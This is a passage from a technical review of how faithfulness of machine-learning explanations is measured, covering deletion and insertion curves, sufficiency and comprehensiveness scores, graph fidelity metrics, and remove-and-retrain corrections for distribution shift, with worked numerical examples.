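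SST takes a fraction of a second per explanation and works on much larger networks than the verifiers can handle, but it doesn't prove that its subsets are sufficient, because an attack can miss a change that would alter the prediction. This may partly explain why SIS does so well here, when only 22% of its MNIST subsets were sufficient in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, even though that paper allowed much smaller changes. The two papers also used different networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the tests alone.

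The comparison with SIS also involves two different models, because SST trains its own network to withstand the attacks while SIS explains an ordinary one. SST trains the selection and the prediction together, so the choice of pixels can encode the prediction, as in L2X. With random replacements on MNIST, SST kept only about five pixels per image, yet the prediction stayed the same 99% of the time. This result is hard to interpret without a test for encoding.

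### Proofs over impossible inputs

A common objection to strict sufficiency is that it covers inputs that never occur. To prove that some pixels determine which digit a model predicts, one has to show that the prediction stays the same however the other pixels are filled in, even with random static. This can make explanations much larger than they need to be for realistic images. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) acknowledges that a proven explanation can include more features than an anchor.

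But some of the extra features are real evidence. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the shape of a 1 often fits inside the shape of a 3, so an explanation for the 1 has to include some of the blank pixels around it, because ink there could turn it into a 3.

One reply is to restrict the proof to inputs close to the original, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* does. But the result then depends mainly on how well the network withstands small changes. If no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can alter the prediction, the empty set is a sufficient explanation, and it doesn't show which part of the image the network used. The limit for CIFAR-10 is only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, as is usual, that is about a quarter of one step, so the proof doesn't cover any other image in the same format.

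Another reply is to exclude impossible combinations of features. Without this restriction, the explanation for the applicant with debts has to include both features, {job, savings}. If everyone with savings has a job, {savings} is enough, because the model approves every real applicant who has savings. But {savings} would also be sufficient if the model used only the job, so this restriction, like conditional removal, can select a feature the model doesn't use.

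Restricting a proof to realistic inputs requires a precise description of which inputs are possible. A bank can write down some of the rules for its loan applications, but nobody has comparable rules for realistic photographs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies how much computation is needed to restrict explanations to inputs that resemble the data. A user who can't describe the possible inputs can still use a verifier to check one subset found by a faster method. If the proof succeeds, the subset is sufficient for every input in the region checked, realistic or not. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the user can judge whether such an input could occur.

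## How faithfulness is measured

Few networks are small enough for proofs, so researchers usually test an explanation by changing the input and recording how the model's output responds. Most measures of faithfulness test either sufficiency, by keeping only the selected features, or necessity, by removing them. The measures differ in how many features they remove, whether they record the class score or the predicted label, and how they average the results. These differences can reverse the ranking of two explanations.

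Faithfulness measures assess whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, not whether it is true of the world. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) point out in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions well without reflecting the process that generated the data.

### Deletion and insertion curves

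The best-known measure is deletion, also called pixel flipping, which Samek and colleagues introduced in 2015. It removes the features of an input in order of importance and averages the class score over the steps. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write it as

deletion = (1/L) Σ s(x without the top k features), for k from 1 to L

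where L is the largest number of features removed. Lower is better, because the score falls early if the ranking starts with features the model depends on. Samek and colleagues also removed the least important pixels first. In that version higher is better, since a good ranking leaves the score intact until late.

Insertion, which comes from the paper on RISE, starts with a blank background and adds the most important features first:

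insertion = (1/L) Σ s(x_top-k), for k from 1 to L

Higher is better. Both averages lie between 0 and 1 if s(x) is a probability. An insertion curve read backwards is the curve for removing the least important features first. So, as with Ra-NEM, a good insertion result doesn't guarantee a good result on the usual deletion curve.

The table adds the starting points and means for the two rankings of the review's words that illustrated this problem with Ra-NEM:

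| Test and ranking | Start | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: "excellent", "superb", "cheap" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Insertion: "excellent", "cheap", "superb" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Deletion: "excellent", "superb", "cheap" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Deletion: "excellent", "cheap", "superb" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

Insertion measures whether the first few words in a ranking are sufficient for the prediction, so the ranking with "cheap" second scores better, while deletion measures whether they are necessary, so the ranking with "superb" second scores better. The comparison of Ra-NEM with other methods subtracts the deletion mean from the insertion mean. Here, that gives 0.05 for the ranking with "superb" second and 0 for the other. The ranking with "superb" second gets the higher combined score only because the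 two rankings differ more in their deletion means than in their insertion means.

Smaller choices also change the figures. Gevaert and colleagues leave the starting point out of their formula, which would make the two deletion means 0.43 and 0.57. They also stop after removing 15% of the pixels, because images become less like the training data as more pixels are removed. But stopping early can change which ranking looks best. If we delete only one word from the review, both rankings in the table leave a score of 0.9, while a ranking that starts with "cheap" leaves 0.7 and looks better than either.

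Some papers measure logits instead of probabilities. For a model with two classes and one output, a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the logit by 2.3. A fall from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers it by only 1.7, even though it changes the predicted class. A paper's deletion figures are therefore hard to interpret unless it states which output it measured, how many deletion steps it used and what replaced the removed pixels.

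A ranking can also do well on deletion if it starts with a few scattered pixels whose removal disrupts the network. Rieger and Hansen's variant, Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), instead removes whole segments of the image in order of their average importance. Gevaert and colleagues use about 100 segments per image and suggest that methods that find the right regions might do better on IROF and worse on ordinary deletion.

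### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

In work on text, two measures from DeYoung and colleagues (2020) are common. For a selected subset S, they are

sufficiency score = s(x) − s(x_S)

comprehensiveness score = s(x) − s(x without S)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, despite the name, because the model stays confident when it sees only the selected words. It has a high comprehensiveness score because the model's confidence falls when those words are removed. Either score can be negative. Hase and colleagues reported negative sufficiency scores for BERT when it was more confident with a few words than with the whole text.

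For the review, the pair "excellent" and "cheap" has a sufficiency score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The pair "excellent" and "superb" has a sufficiency score of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The first pair is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. If a paper reports only one of these scores, that choice determines which kind of explanation ranks higher.

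Researchers often average each score over several subset sizes so that the result doesn't depend on just one. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) rank the tokens of a text with LIME or Kernel SHAP and average over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If we average over every size, these scores contain the same information as the curves, because average comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the mean deletion score and average sufficiency is s(x) minus the mean insertion score. For the ranking "excellent", "superb", "cheap", these averages are 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 and 0.9 − 0.60 = 0.30.

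These scores also depend on how the average is taken. The formula that Tropeano and colleagues print starts at k = 0, so it has one more term than there are selection sizes. If the extra term stands for an empty selection, it adds nothing to the comprehensiveness total, but it increases the sufficiency total by the full difference between the model's outputs for the whole text and for an empty one. With the same model and the same ranking of "excellent", "cheap", "superb", averaging over one and two words gives a sufficiency score of 0.1, and including the empty selection raises it to 0.33.

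Both scores can range from −1 to 1, but for any one input neither can exceed s(x), which complicates comparisons between models. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and tested the explanations on eight datasets. Faithfulness often got worse, sometimes while accuracy stayed the same.

Lower confidence could explain part of a change like this. Suppose removing layers lowers a model's score for a text from 0.9 to 0.6, and deleting the same five words lowers the score to 0.1 in both the full and the reduced model. Comprehensiveness falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though those words account for most of the score in both models. Reporting the average s(x) next to the two scores would let readers check for this.

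### Counting features until the prediction changes

The measures so far follow one class, but the predicted label also depends on the others. A network's logit for "dog" could stay at 5 while removing pixels raises its logit for "cat" from 3 to 6. The prediction would change, and a deletion curve based on the logit for "dog" would stay flat. Gevaert and colleagues therefore introduce two measures that count features instead of averaging scores:

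- **Minimal subset deletion** is the smallest k for which removing the top k features changes the predicted class.
- **Minimal subset insertion** is the smallest k for which the top k features alone receive the original class.

Both range from 1 to the number of features d, and lower is better. The 16.8% figure for Ra-NEM on ResNet-50 was a minimal subset deletion score, expressed as a percentage of the image.

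Suppose the invented model classifies a review as positive when the score is at least 0.5. For the ranking "excellent", "superb", "cheap", the prediction changes after two deletions. If "cheap" is ranked second instead, the prediction changes after three deletions, because "superb" alone still scores 0.7. Minimal subset insertion gives both rankings the same result, because "excellent" alone is enough for a positive prediction.

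These counts are easy to understand, but they ignore everything after the first change. In the earlier example of the review "not bad, good", the full text scores 0.9, "bad, good" scores 0.4 and "good" scores 0.8. If a ranking starts with "not" and then "bad", deleting "not" makes the verdict negative and deleting "bad" makes it positive again, but the deletion count is still 1, the best possible result. For the insertion count, almost any ranking gets a 1 if the model would give even a blank input the original class.

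### Testing all the scores of an attribution

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the features. Two other measures test whether an attribution's actual scores predict the model's behaviour.

Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, removes many random subsets of n features and reports the correlation, across subsets, between the sum of the removed features' scores and the fall in the model's output. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Gevaert and colleagues use 100 random subsets per image. Because this is a tiny sample of the possible pixel subsets, they also propose a version that removes random segments.

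The result can depend entirely on n, the number of words removed at a time. The review's Shapley values are 0.3 for "excellent", 0.3 for "superb" and 0.2 for "cheap". Removing one word at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.2, so the word with the lowest Shapley value has the largest effect and the correlation is −1. Removing two words at a time lowers the output by 0.6 for the synonyms and by 0.2 for each of the other two pairs. The Shapley values sum to 0.6 for the synonyms and 0.5 for each of the other pairs, so the correlation is +1.

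Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, extends the idea to any change in the input. Let I be the amount subtracted from each feature and e the attribution. The dot product I·e multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results, which gives the fall in output that the attribution predicts. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

infidelity = E[(β I·e − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

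β = E[I·e × (s(x) − s(x − I))] / E[(I·e)²]

The factor β rescales the attribution to fit the observed falls as closely as possible, so doubling every score does not change the infidelity. Lower infidelity is better, and with this β it lies between 0 and 1 if s is a probability. Gevaert and colleagues use two kinds of change. One replaces the whole image with random noise around zero. The other removes a random square, because removing a single pixel takes away little information while its neighbours remain. They sample 1,000 changes for each image.

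Suppose each word in the review is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and infidelity is averaged over the seven ways of removing at least one word. The Shapley values then have an infidelity of 0.0323. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.0321, achieved by scoring each synonym 0.225 and "cheap" 0.125. No attribution can reach zero because each word gets a single score, while "superb" matters only when "excellent" is missing. The Shapley values are therefore close to optimal on this measure, but their top two words are still the wrong pair for anyone who wants a sufficient subset.

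The table compares the two pairs on all the measures except sensitivity-n. Where a measure needs a full ranking, the unselected word comes last. For infidelity, the selected words score 1 and the unselected word scores 0.

| Measure | Range | Better | "excellent", "superb" | "excellent", "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean insertion | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mean deletion | 0 to 1 | lower | 0.55 | 0.65 |
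| Sufficiency score | −1 to 1 | lower | 0.2 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness score | −1 to 1 | higher | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Minimal subset insertion | 1 to d | lower | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal subset deletion | 1 to d | lower | 2 | 3 |
| Infidelity | 0 to 1 | lower | 0.038 | 0.053 |

Four measures favour the synonyms and two favour the other pair. Comparing the pairs by this count would be a mistake, because three of those four measures remove the selected words first and are therefore closely related tests.

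### Graph measures with the same names

Papers on graphs usually report measures called Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, define them as

Fidelity+ = s(x) − s(x without S)

Fidelity− = s(x) − s(x_S)

These are the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores under other names, so Fidelity+ should be high and Fidelity− should be low. The characterization score, from an evaluation framework called GraphFramEx, combines them in a harmonic mean:

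characterization = 2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−)

Higher scores are better. The synonyms score 0.69 and "excellent" with "cheap" scores 0.33, the same as on Verma and colleagues' fidelity measure. Even a perfectly sufficient explanation scores badly when the graph contains a second copy of the evidence.

Guo and colleagues give the score a range of 0 to 1, but this holds only if Fidelity+ isn't negative. Suppose a prediction has a class score of 0.65, which rises to 0.95 when we remove the explanation and falls to 0.05 when we keep only the explanation. Then Fidelity+ is −0.3, Fidelity− is 0.6, and the formula gives −2.4. A few cases like this could dominate an average, so the two parts are also worth reporting separately.

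Other recent papers use the same names for different quantities. *QGShap* estimates Shapley values for the nodes of small graphs with a simulated quantum computer, and *GRAFT* finds the node attributes that a GNN relies on for each class. Their definitions, from Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, and Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, compare with the first one as follows:

| Source | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
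|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | score lost when S is removed; higher is better | score lost when only S is kept; lower is better |
| Jena and colleagues | score gained when only S is kept; higher is better | score lost when S is removed; described as better when lower |
| Sahoo and Mishra | accuracy lost when the top 20 attributes are removed; higher is better | accuracy retained with only the top 20 attributes; higher is better |

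A Fidelity− of 0.8 would therefore mean a nearly useless explanation under the first definition and a very good one under the third. Under the second, it would mean that removing the selected nodes destroys the prediction, which should be a good result. Jena and colleagues write that an effective explanation has a low Fidelity− because removing its nodes substantially changes the prediction, but under their formula a substantial fall in the prediction makes Fidelity− high.

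The Fidelity+ of 1.00 reported for QGShap is impossible under the paper's own formula, which subtracts the score of the full graph from the score of the selected nodes. The classifier has two classes, so the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5 for the full graph, and the difference can't exceed 0.5. The reported figure may be the score of the selected nodes before the subtraction, which can reach 1. Whatever the cause, a reader who relied on the metric's name or the printed formula would misread the number.

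"Fidelity" without a sign is also ambiguous. In the comparison of SubgraphX with other graph methods, it meant the drop in the class score after removing the explanation, which is the first definition of Fidelity+. Figures from different papers can be compared only after checking the formulas and, ideally, the code.

Sparsity also has more than one definition. For a selected subset, it is usually the share of features left out, 1 − |S|/d, so higher values mean smaller explanations. Jena and colleagues compute it from an attribution, as the share of nodes whose score is less than a tenth of the highest score. If the review's words were nodes, all their Shapley values would be at least a tenth of the highest, so the sparsity would be 0. Keeping the top two words would give 1/3 under the usual definition. Both definitions measure only an explanation's size, so a random selection can be as sparse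 as a faithful one.

### Equal sizes and random selections

Larger explanations have an unfair advantage on these measures. Selecting all three words of the review gives a sufficiency score of 0, a comprehensiveness score of 0.8 and a characterization score of 0.89. All three scores are at least as good as those of either pair, even though this explanation leaves nothing out. Researchers therefore need to compare methods at the same sparsity, or plot the scores over a range of sizes.

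The number of features selected can affect accuracy more than the choice of method does. Sahoo and Mishra tested a GNN on Cora, a network of scientific papers with 1,433 attributes per paper. The GNN retained an accuracy of 0.584 with the top five attributes for each class, 0.680 with the top ten and 0.793 with the top 20. When selecting the top 20, their method and the simpler of its two serious competitors differed by only 0.02.

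Even at equal sparsity, a score is hard to interpret without the score of a random selection, because some models keep their predictions when most of the input is missing, while others lose them after any small change. Random pairs of words from the review have an average characterization score of 0.45. The synonyms score 0.23 above this average, while "excellent" with "cheap" scores 0.12 below it, even though that pair preserves the full class score. Comparing with random selection corrects for the model and the size of the explanation, but not for the wrong choice of measure.

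Guo and colleagues' benchmark compares explanations with randomly chosen edges. They trained eight graph models on each of eight datasets and used gradients to explain the predictions for individual nodes. They ranked each edge by the sum of the gradient sizes at its two end nodes. For each prediction, they computed the characterization score of the top 10% of edges within two steps of the node, then subtracted the characterization score of the same number of random edges. They call this difference the lift and multiply it by 100.

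GFT, a model pretrained on several kinds of graph, had the highest average lift at 31.3. GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, had 27.2, and GIT, another pretrained model, had 24.3. The other five models averaged 14.0 or less. The lift also varied widely between datasets. GraphSAGE's was 51.8 on a network of Wikipedia articles and 12.0 on the citation network Citeseer. On a network of crowdsourcing workers, GraphMAE's lift was only 1.2, so the edges with the largest gradients were hardly better than random ones.

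Guo and colleagues conclude that being able to produce an explanation doesn't make it faithful. Their results clearly support this, since the same gradient method did well on some models and badly on others. But a low lift can have causes other than a poor method. If a model classifies nodes mostly by their own attributes, removing edges barely affects it, so Fidelity+ is close to zero for every selection and no method can achieve much lift. If many edges carry the same evidence, removing a tenth of them may not affect the prediction either. Comparing several explanation methods on the same model would help to distinguish a poor method from a model that is hard to explain with a few edges.

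Beating random selection is also a low bar. Sahoo and Mishra included a second baseline that never consults the model and simply picks the attributes that are most common in each class of the training data. The table shows the accuracy the GNN retained with 20 attributes:

| Dataset | GRAFT | Most common attributes | Random attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 |
| PubMed | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 |
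| Coauthor-CS | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 |
| Computers | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 |
| Squirrel | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 |

On Cora, GRAFT beats random selection by 0.64, but simple counting accounts for nearly all of that lead, so the lead isn't strong evidence that GRAFT found what the model uses. On Coauthor-CS, counting does better than GRAFT. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that these scores show whether the data contain attributes that distinguish the classes, not which ones this particular GNN relies on. The clearer evidence for GRAFT comes from PubMed and Computers, where it beats the counting baseline by 0.12 and 0.08.

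## Correcting measures for distribution shift

Most of these measures run the model on inputs with features removed, so a fall in the class score may come from distribution shift instead of lost evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new ResNet-50s trained on photographs altered in the same way were 63.53% accurate. Much of the information about the class was still in the photographs, although the original network couldn't use it.

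### How the replacement reorders the methods

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the choice of replacement for removed pixels changes the ranking of explanation methods as well as their scores. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacements, including random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, and shuffled or locally averaged pixels. The ranking changed so much that a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method. Deletion rankings for a vision transformer were just as unstable.

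This can happen even in a linear model. Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 1). Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the deletion score is lowest if we remove x₁ first. Now suppose we instead remove a feature by adding random noise between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. This raises the output on average by 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the deletion score is lowest if we remove x₂ first.

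Picard and colleagues prove that when removed features are replaced with zeros, the best methods for a linear model rank features by weight times value, as integrated gradients and occlusion do. They also claim that replacing features with noise between 0 and 1 makes plain gradients the best method. The example contradicts this claim, because the gradient ranks x₁ first. Their proof also puts the weights in the wrong order. They are still right that the best ranking depends on the replacement.

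Insertion rankings were more stable on the ResNet-50, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. They suggest that insertion favours methods whose first few pixels quickly bring the image close to the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as in the comparison of Ra-NEM with other methods, didn't give stable rankings either.

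A replacement should remove information without making the image unfamiliar to the network, but no existing replacement did both well. The replacements that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data. With most replacements, the network confidently predicted a class even when the whole image was replaced. Generative models produce more natural images, but they can put the removed evidence back.

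Picard and colleagues instead optimize an image for each network so that the activations just before the network's final layer are close to zero, and use that image's pixels as replacements. This gave a better trade-off, but both criteria depend on the network's internal activations, which the optimization controls directly. A photograph with only some of its pixels replaced may still be unfamiliar, and a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct.

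### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them. Their benchmark is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

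An attribution method does well if accuracy falls quickly as more pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), and trained five networks for each method and removal level.

With retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. This was true on all three datasets and at every removal level. These methods had seemed to work without retraining, but with it they also did no better than an edge filter that doesn't depend on the network.

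SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the image, was no better than random either. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

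The main objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a model uses only the word "excellent", but every review that contains "excellent" also contains "superb". An explanation that selects "excellent" is correct. When ROAR deletes the word from every review and trains a new model, that model learns to use "superb" instead, so accuracy stays the same. An explanation that selects "superb", which the original model ignores, gets the same score.

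Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. They test several removal levels so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal redundancy, but the drop doesn't show which of the redundant features the original model used.

ROAR also seems to give better scores to smooth attribution maps, probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing a solid patch loses more of it than removing scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than its own method on CIFAR-10, and that smoothing its own method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows theoretically that an attribution with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score.

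### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that a retrained network can infer an image's class from the positions of the removed pixels. In their example, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation selects the object, and ROAR removes it. But the hole is on the same side, so the retrained network can still answer correctly. Because accuracy stays high, the good explanation gets a bad score.

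They split the information that the altered image gives about the class into three terms:

I(image; class) = I(image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | image)

The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once we know the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask can be determined from the image, for example when every hole is the same solid colour.

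Rong and colleagues measured how much class information masks contain by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together. A small network trained to find the replaced pixels made almost no errors when they were filled with a solid colour, but many more when they were interpolated this way.

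Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table shows the correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Rankings compared | Solid colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels removed first or last, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important pixels removed first or last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
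| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, most important last | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With interpolation, retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The higher correlations suggest that the shape of the holes had distorted the earlier rankings, but they don't show that the new rankings are correct. The two removal orders test necessity and sufficiency, so a faithful explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, and Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement might not be desirable. Interpolation can also leave evidence in the image. If we remove the middle of a red car, for example, the method fills it with red from the edges. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD, like ROAR, tends to favour blurry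 attribution maps.

### Keeping the top features and retraining

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, doubt ROAR's finding that integrated gradients is worse than random. They attribute the finding to pixels with strongly negative scores, which are often part of the object. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels remain in the image.

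Suppose a network has to distinguish kites from eagles, and a hooked beak raises the logit for "kite" by 1 and the logit for "eagle" by 2. If the logits are 3 and 1 without the beak, adding the beak lowers the probability of "kite" from 0.88 to 0.73, so the beak gets a negative score. ROAR then removes much of the kite but leaves its beak, and a new network can learn to recognize kites from the beak.

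Some of Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Squaring the scores, which moves strongly negative pixels to the top of the ranking, raised the three basic methods from worse than random to slightly better than random. But squaring alone didn't explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

One solution is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, replace the others and retrain the model, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. To score well, an explanation then only has to include enough evidence for the class, whereas under ROAR it must include all of that evidence.

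Their fastest version, KAFT-C, doesn't train a new network. It starts with the original network and updates only the final layer, using a tenth of the training images. They estimate that this is 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run the test with the top pixels removed, this time ranked by absolute value, and report the area between the two accuracy curves. Higher is better:

| Dataset and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
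|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

When ROAR removed 90% of the pixels from images in the three smaller datasets, all three methods did worse than random, and their order depended on the dataset. In Cai and colleagues' own tests, integrated gradients consistently came first on these datasets, as they expected from theory, and they count this in favour of their tests. This argument is partly circular, because the tests are supposed to establish which method is best.

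On the Swin transformer, integrated gradients did little better than random. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the method's straight path, which may cross long flat regions or make the effects of different features cancel out. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the score to 30.1, which supports their explanation.

Keeping the top pixels creates another problem, because a mask can now score well by revealing the class. An L2X selector that encodes the digit in the position of a single pixel could get an excellent score. Updating only the final layer probably makes such codes harder to learn but doesn't rule them out. Comparing with random pixels doesn't correct for this either, because a random mask contains no information about the class. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining, but found that this barely distinguished between methods.

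### Removing only part of the explanation

Graph measures have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs. In MUTAG, an explanation consisting of a nitro group has only two bonds, so Fidelity− runs the GNN on a graph much smaller than a normal molecule. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, list 16 earlier papers that measured sufficiency or necessity and report that 14 of them did not account for distribution shift.

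Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, leave the GNN unchanged, because evaluators usually have to treat it as a black box that they can't retrain. They reduce the distribution shift by removing fewer edges. Instead of removing all of the explanation S, or everything outside it, robust fidelity removes only a random fraction and averages over many draws:

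robust Fidelity+ = E[s(x) − s(x without a random fraction α⁺ of S)]

robust Fidelity− = E[s(x) − s(x without a random fraction α⁻ of the features outside S)]

If both fractions are 1, these are the ordinary measures. With smaller fractions, the altered graphs stay closer to the training data. On synthetic and real datasets, Zheng and colleagues found that robust fidelity agreed more closely with comparisons against known explanations than the ordinary measures did.

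But removing only part of an explanation can hide redundancy within it. If the explanation of the review is "excellent" and "superb", removing both words lowers the score by 0.6, but removing either one has no effect, so robust Fidelity+ with α⁺ = 1/2 is 0. For "excellent" and "cheap" it is 0.1, because removing "cheap" lowers the score by 0.2 and removing "excellent" doesn't lower it. Robust Fidelity+ therefore ranks this pair above the synonyms, reversing the order given by ordinary Fidelity+. Distribution shift doesn't cause this reversal, since the invented model handles short reviews well.

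Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that a model may be unreliable even when only a few features are missing, and that removing a fixed fraction of a large explanation can still remove many features. F-Fidelity therefore fine-tunes the model on inputs with up to a fraction β of their features randomly removed, and never removes more than that fraction in the test. With 1,000 features and β = 0.1, the limit is 100. If an explanation has 400 features and α⁺ is 0.5, robust fidelity removes 200 of them, while F-Fidelity removes 100.

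Because the fine-tuning uses random removals, the model can't learn to predict the class from the shape of a particular method's explanations. Researchers can also use one fine-tuned model to compare all the methods, whereas ROAR needs new models for each one.

One test of F-Fidelity adds increasing amounts of random error to the output of an explanation method. More error should mean a worse score, so the correct ranking is known in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures. Ordinary fidelity sometimes gave random explanations better scores than explanations that matched the known answer. This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect random errors, but real explanation methods may also make systematic errors, such as always leaving out a redundant feature.

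Zheng and colleagues also show that F-Fidelity can help choose the size of an explanation. If the method being tested is faithful, the score stays constant over certain ranges of k, and the length of these ranges depends on how many features really matter.

### What each correction holds fixed

ROAR alters inputs in the same way as an ordinary deletion test but retrains the model. ROAD and robust fidelity keep the original model and alter the inputs differently, while F-Fidelity changes both the model and the way inputs are altered.

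| Measure | Model tested | Altered inputs | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | new models for each method and removal level | top features replaced with a solid colour | redundant features, the shape of the holes, negative scores |
| KAFT-C | original model with an updated final layer | top features kept, others replaced | selections that reveal the class |
| ROAD | original model | holes filled by noisy interpolation | evidence that interpolation puts back |
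| Robust fidelity | original model | only a fraction of the features removed | redundancy within the explanation |
| F-Fidelity | model fine-tuned once on random removals | a capped number of features removed | the same redundancy, and changes in what the model uses |

To evaluate explanations of a particular model, it is better to test that model than a retrained one, which may learn to use features that the original ignored. Some distribution shift will remain, so researchers should repeat the test with several replacements and report whether the ranking changes. ROAR is better suited to finding which features of a dataset contain information about the label.

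Zhang and colleagues also train new models, but they use distribution shift as part of the test. They train a GNN to ignore the nodes that an explanation leaves out, then test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs, such as heavier molecules. The score is the percentage improvement in accuracy over an ordinary GNN. On graphs with planted triangles, using the known triangles as explanations improved accuracy by up to 10.6%.

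Many explanation methods scored zero on the same graphs, mainly because the procedure had reduced their explanations to a three-node path that matched almost everything. The score also doesn't measure faithfulness to the original model. If a GNN relies on a misleading cue, a faithful explanation will select that cue and should score badly.

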